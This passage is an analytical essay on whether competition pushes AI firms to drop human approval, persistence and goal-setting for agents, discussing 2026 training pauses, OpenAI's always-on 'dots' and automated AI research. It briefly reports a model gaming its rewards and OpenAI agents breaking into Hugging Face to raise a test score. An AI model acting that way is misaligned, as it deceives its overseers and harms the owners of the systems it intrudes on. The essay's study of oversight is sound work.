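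Anthropic had also slowed some of its work before the summer's incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, because staff couldn't review tasks as fast as the company produced them, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Faulty tasks teach a model to cheat, which makes the product worse, so Anthropic had a selfish reason to fix them whatever its rivals did.

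In February 2026, however, Anthropic had withdrawn its formal promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on. The pause that summer doesn't refute this argument, because Anthropic chose to stop for a few weeks when it thought this was worthwhile, whereas the promise would have obliged it to stop for as long as necessary while its competitors kept going.

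The summer pauses also don't show what happens when only one company stops. Both companies had incidents at about the same time, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

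### Calls for agreement

The companies themselves said that acting alone wasn't enough. In June, Anthropic said that having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development would be good for the world, and OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which it said needs coordination between government and industry.

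*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. The pause gives developers time to analyse the danger and put precautions in place. Under such a scheme, Astra might have triggered a wider pause, since OpenAI announced on 1 September that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, after tightening its own security.

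### How long one firm can wait

A company that is ahead can keep its lead more easily through a short pause than through a permanent loss of speed. Suppose one AI company is eight weeks ahead of a rival that never slows down. After a two-week pause it is still six weeks ahead, and four such pauses would use up the lead. If precautions instead make all its work 10 per cent slower than the rival's, it loses about five weeks a year and the lead lasts about eighteen months. A company that starts level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses or slows down. This is one reason why a firm may pause after an accident but resist a rule that slows it every day.

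Whether a firm will accept the delay also depends on who benefits. OpenAI had a strong interest in stopping its agents from breaking into other companies, since it could face lawsuits, lose customers or have its own systems damaged. But after the Hugging Face incident, Altman said that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most of that benefit would go to people outside the company, while the company would bear the delay. A firm may slow down for a few weeks out of conscience or caution, but a year-long slowdown would probably need an agreement.

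A hospital that has a person check its AI agent's prescriptions protects itself from lawsuits, and probably doesn't need to know what other hospitals do. A nuclear power whose forces can survive an attack can keep a person in the launch decision even if its rival doesn't. But when the fastest firm takes most of the business and people outside it suffer most of the harm, a careful firm can't preserve human approval for long just by setting an example. It needs a rule that also covers its rivals, and someone to check that they obey it.

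Human approval would be harder to check than a training pause. A large training run uses so much electricity and computing power that an inspector with access to the data centre could probably tell whether it had stopped. A log of approvals wouldn't show whether people had really reviewed the decisions, so the inspector would also have to plant errors and see whether the approvers caught them.

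## Without approval of each action, do people still supply the goals and the persistence?

A firm that stops approving its AI agent's actions may still choose the agent's goals and decide every few hours or days whether it should continue. Those decisions take time, so competition for speed could remove people from them too. But an agent needs a new goal far less often than it needs an approval, so letting software choose the goals saves less time.

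### Seconds, hours and weeks

Suppose an agent can work day and night but depends on a person for three things. After every 10 seconds of work it needs an approval, which takes 30 seconds. After every four hours of work it needs someone to restart it or choose its next step, and it waits four hours on average because that person is often asleep or busy. Every six weeks it needs a new goal, which its owner takes two days to choose. The table treats each delay as if it were the only one, and all the numbers are invented.

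| What the person supplies | Work between requests | Wait each time | Speed without the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 times as fast |
| Restarts and next steps | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 times as fast |
| Goals | 6 weeks | 2 days | 1.05 times as fast |

The firm gains most by dropping approvals. After that, its longest delay is waiting for restarts. If software also takes over restarts, only the two days for choosing a goal remain. A firm would have to be in a very close race to give up control of its goals for an extra 5 per cent. Pressure for speed therefore affects approvals first, then persistence, then goals, and it weakens at each stage.

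The owner can often avoid the delay between goals by choosing the next goal while the agent is still working on the current one. Approvals and next steps are harder to decide in advance, because the right next step usually depends on how the previous one turned out.

Faster AI would increase the pressure to stop waiting for people to set goals. If the agent worked ten times as fast, it would finish a six-week goal in about four days, and a two-day wait for the next goal would then take up about a third of its time. But some goals would still take six weeks, because their length doesn't depend on the agent's speed. A shop testing a new product, for example, has to wait for customers to buy it, however fast its software is.

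### Choosing ends is rarely urgent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which people keep choosing the goals. He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, rather than the single agent with its own long-term goals that many writers had pictured. One service might translate documents, another design a computer chip, and a third check the design for faults. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources, then deliver the result. Some services would help engineers build new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any system pursuing an aim beyond its current task.

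Drexler accepted that competition would push people out of some tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where he thought speed would favour direct control by software. But he saw little competitive reason to hand over strategic decisions, because they usually leave time for a person to choose. AI services could help people choose better by proposing several plans and criticising each other's. He also expected senior people to keep their authority.

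Besides how much time owners have, another reason to expect them to keep choosing the goals is that software might choose goals they don't want. Dropping approval of each action gets an owner what she wanted sooner, at the risk of more mistakes. But if the owner of a small shop wants a quiet business she can run until she retires, she gains nothing from an agent that rapidly turns it into a chain of twelve shops.

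An owner who wants a quiet business could still lose her customers if the shop across the road grows by letting its agent pursue whatever is most profitable. That shop's owner has kept only the goal of making money and lets the agent choose what sort of business to run. Shareholders in a large company often want little more than profit from its managers, so they might accept the same arrangement with software. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for people who care how they reach their goal as well as whether they reach it.

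### How goals could drift

An agent with a broad goal has to choose smaller goals to reach it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face to get a higher test score, and people objected as soon as they found out. Drift from what people intended is harder to notice when each smaller goal looks sensible.

Suppose the shop owner tells her agent to raise profits by 10%. In January it recommends dropping vegetables that sell slowly. In March it reports that some regular customers have stopped coming, and proposes advertising to commuters. The commuters want breakfast, so by autumn the shop has a coffee counter where the vegetables used to be. The owner agreed to every change, and the sales figures supported each one. She may be delighted with the result, but she never chose between running a grocer's and a café. If asked in January, she might have kept the grocer's.

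She could also lose the ability to judge the proposals. If the agent runs the advertising, deals with suppliers and writes the monthly summary, she knows only what the summary contains. Approving next month's goals could then become as nominal as approving forty orders at six in the morning. This would be harder to detect, because approving a goal takes a few seconds even after a week of thought.

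There is some evidence that people don't yet agree to everything. Claude Code users, for example, reject far more of the agent's plans than of its individual commands. But programmers usually understand the program they are changing, and a plan for an afternoon's coding is much easier to judge than a plan for a year of business. Drift of this kind would also take months or years to develop, and few people have used one agent for the same purpose for that long.

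Software has also begun to suggest tasks to people. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that spots a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks whether the shop will match the lower price, and requests a refund once the user approves. Like most people, the user wanted to save money, but the agent came up with this way of doing it. That seems harmless with a television, but if an agent suggested most of someone's projects, that person could end up choosing from a list they had no part in writing.

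### Who restarts the work?

Persistence falls between approving each action and setting the goals. The shop owner used to supply it by remembering to restock every Monday, but software can take this over in several ways.

An agent that can do longer tasks needs fewer restarts, so it relies less on a person's persistence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though the model may finish much sooner. A person can hand over two days' work at once instead of returning every hour with the next piece.

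A schedule can replace the person who starts each task. ChatGPT could run tasks at set times and respond to certain events in e-mail and other programs before OpenAI released its latest agents. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes an earlier product that teams could schedule and that kept running in the cloud while its users were away. Someone still had to decide once what the agent should do and when.

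On 29 September 2026, OpenAI went further and introduced "dots", which it describes as "always-on agents" (*Introducing dots*). Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users give dots goals and define what they may do on their own, and dots "take on ongoing responsibility" (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). A dot works out the next steps and returns to the user only when something needs attention or permission (TechRadar, *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*). It can also do recurring work, follow up on tasks and pass some of them to other agents (Shivam, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, 2026).

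If the shop owner gave a dot the goal of keeping her shelves full, it could supply nearly all of the persistence she used to supply. It would check the stock, chase the supplier and prepare for Easter without waiting for Monday. Drexler describes services that finish a limited task and stop, but her goal has no natural end, and the dot keeps information from one conversation to the next. The goal is still hers, and she can pause the dot at any time.

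OpenAI has limited what a dot can do without a request. The company's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, call this unrequested work "proactive research". The dot can read sources the user has connected and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages to other people, change content through connected apps or control a browser. Users can't remove these restrictions in their settings. For other work, users can decide which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts, much like the automated checks on coding agents.

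Software can take over the persistence while a person keeps the approvals, the reverse of the order in the table. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) gives the example of a dot that finds an unsent invoice and prepares it for the user to approve. Approving the invoice takes a minute and may prevent an embarrassing mistake, but remembering that nobody has sent it takes constant attention, and a person who forgets may delay it for a month. The table covers only the time saved when a person answers reliably, so it shows where pressure for speed is strongest but not what every product will automate first.

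Users of always-on agents don't need to be in a race either. Someone who wants help with a refund or dinner plans isn't competing with anyone. But the companies that sell the agents are, and Digital Trends notes that OpenAI launched dots days after Meta's Muse had dominated the app charts. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sell similar products. Their competition for customers could lead millions of people who never needed to save time to adopt persistent software because it is convenient.

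OpenAI expanded access to dots quickly. At first they were available mainly to subscribers on its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* gave 18 November as the date when large organisations would get them unless an administrator opted out. By 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI was offering them worldwide on its cheaper Plus plan. Many people with access may use a dot as they would an ordinary chatbot, so it would be more useful to know how many dots have worked on the same goal for a month, and how often their users changed or cancelled that goal.

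A user may also find it hard to learn why a dot has been doing something for weeks. At launch, users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal. Disconnecting an app stopped the dot from reading new data from it but didn't erase what the dot had already stored. To clear its memory, a user had to reset the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. If the shop owner's dot had wrongly concluded in May that she wanted to stop selling vegetables, she might have learned of the mistake only from the dot's behaviour.

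### AI research as a test

Companies that build AI have the most capable agents, staff who know how to use them, and strong rivals. Research also needs people on all three time scales, to approve commands, to decide what to try after a failed experiment, and to choose which problems are worth months of work. If competition were already causing people to stop setting the goals, it would likely be happening at these companies. But nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

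OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, a person still supplies the goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and measured the result itself.

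By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, and doesn't mean that each researcher's agents could replace three colleagues. An agent can spend eight hours on work that a person would have finished in one, or on work that nobody needed.

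OpenAI's figures on interventions are a better guide to persistence. Over roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a restart, a correction or a change of mind. Someone who restarted an agent that had stopped was supplying persistence, while a researcher who noticed that the experiment was pointless was supplying judgement. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

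People still supply some of the persistence in OpenAI's research, but agents are taking over parts of it. Agents' output for monitoring experiments and giving technical help grew notably between January and August. Fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held for help with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. When an experiment breaks, researchers increasingly ask an agent to get it running again.

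High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This fits Drexler's view that people will keep the strategic decisions, but it is weak evidence, because plans are short. If an agent wrote 20 words to choose a project and 20,000 words of code to test the idea, planning would be about 0.1 per cent of its output, even though it had made the strategic decision. OpenAI does say that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

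Anthropic tested the choice of next steps more directly. According to a summary by gentic.news, its best model in November 2025 chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. A researcher can still improve on the April model's choices if she can tell which cases are in the other 36 per cent. If she can't, she would do best to accept its choice every time, and software would then be choosing the next steps even though she formally approved them.

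According to Anthropic, people still have an advantage in deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Persistence requires the second skill too, because an always-on agent that keeps retrying without judging well when to stop could spend a great deal of money on a hopeless idea.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Such a share can jump when many tasks cross the threshold for "leading" at about the same time, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people lost a quarter of their influence in six months. Supervising work that Claude leads is closer to being on the loop than in it.

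The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic thinks it is on a path where people keep choosing the direction while AI does much more of the work, so that a company of 100 people could do what now takes 10,000. Each person would then direct work that now takes 100 people, which leaves 24 minutes of a 40-hour week for each of those full-time jobs. In that time, a manager can set a goal and ask about the results, but the software would have to set most of the smaller goals.

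The companies also hope to automate more of the persistence. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines systems that work "indefinitely" and amount to a whole research laboratory in a data centre. Such a laboratory would differ from a research intern mainly in how long it could work without somebody telling it what to do next. People could still choose its goals, but they might need to do so only every few months.

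### What makes it stop

The risk depends greatly on whether a system has lost only human approval or human persistence too. A fraudster who uses an agent to trick pensioners out of their savings supplies the goal in every row of the table, so the agent needs no goal of its own.

| Who approves each message | Who restarts the work | What ends the fraud, if nobody else intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | The fraudster | He refuses, or stops turning up |
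| Software | The fraudster | He stops turning up |
| Software | Software | He decides to switch it off, or the money runs out |

In the first two rows, the fraud ends if he gets bored, frightened or arrested. If he has to restart the agent every Monday, and each week there is a 2 per cent chance that he gives up for good, the fraud has about a 35 per cent chance of still running after a year. If the agent restarts itself, it could go on collecting money after he has lost interest. The company that runs the agent might stop it, and OpenAI promises to pause or stop a dot if its systems detect malicious instructions or behaviour. A criminal who runs a model on his own computers wouldn't face that safeguard.

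Honest users face a milder version of the same problem. A person who has to restart a task every week also has to decide, however briefly, that it is still worth doing. An always-on agent keeps pursuing the goal until she cancels it. The shop owner's agent might keep negotiating for a bigger shop after she has decided to retire, because she told her family but not the agent. For some tasks, people want this persistence. An agent that checks a hospital's computers for security flaws every night is safer than a technician who sometimes forgets.

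A system that persists on its own can look much like one with its own goals. It works through the night, tries another way when the first one fails, and continues even if nobody cares about the result. The practical difference is that a person can still change or cancel the goal it was given, provided somebody remembers the agent is running, has access to it and can work out what it is doing.

Giving goals an expiry date could restore some of the old protection. An agent could stop after 30 days unless its user renewed the goal, so neglect would end the work as it used to. If renewal took five minutes and could be done in advance, the agent would lose no time, and even a firm in a close race could adopt this rule. Users might start renewing goals without reading them, as they do with other requests, but an agent whose owner had died, gone to prison or lost interest would still stop within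 a month.
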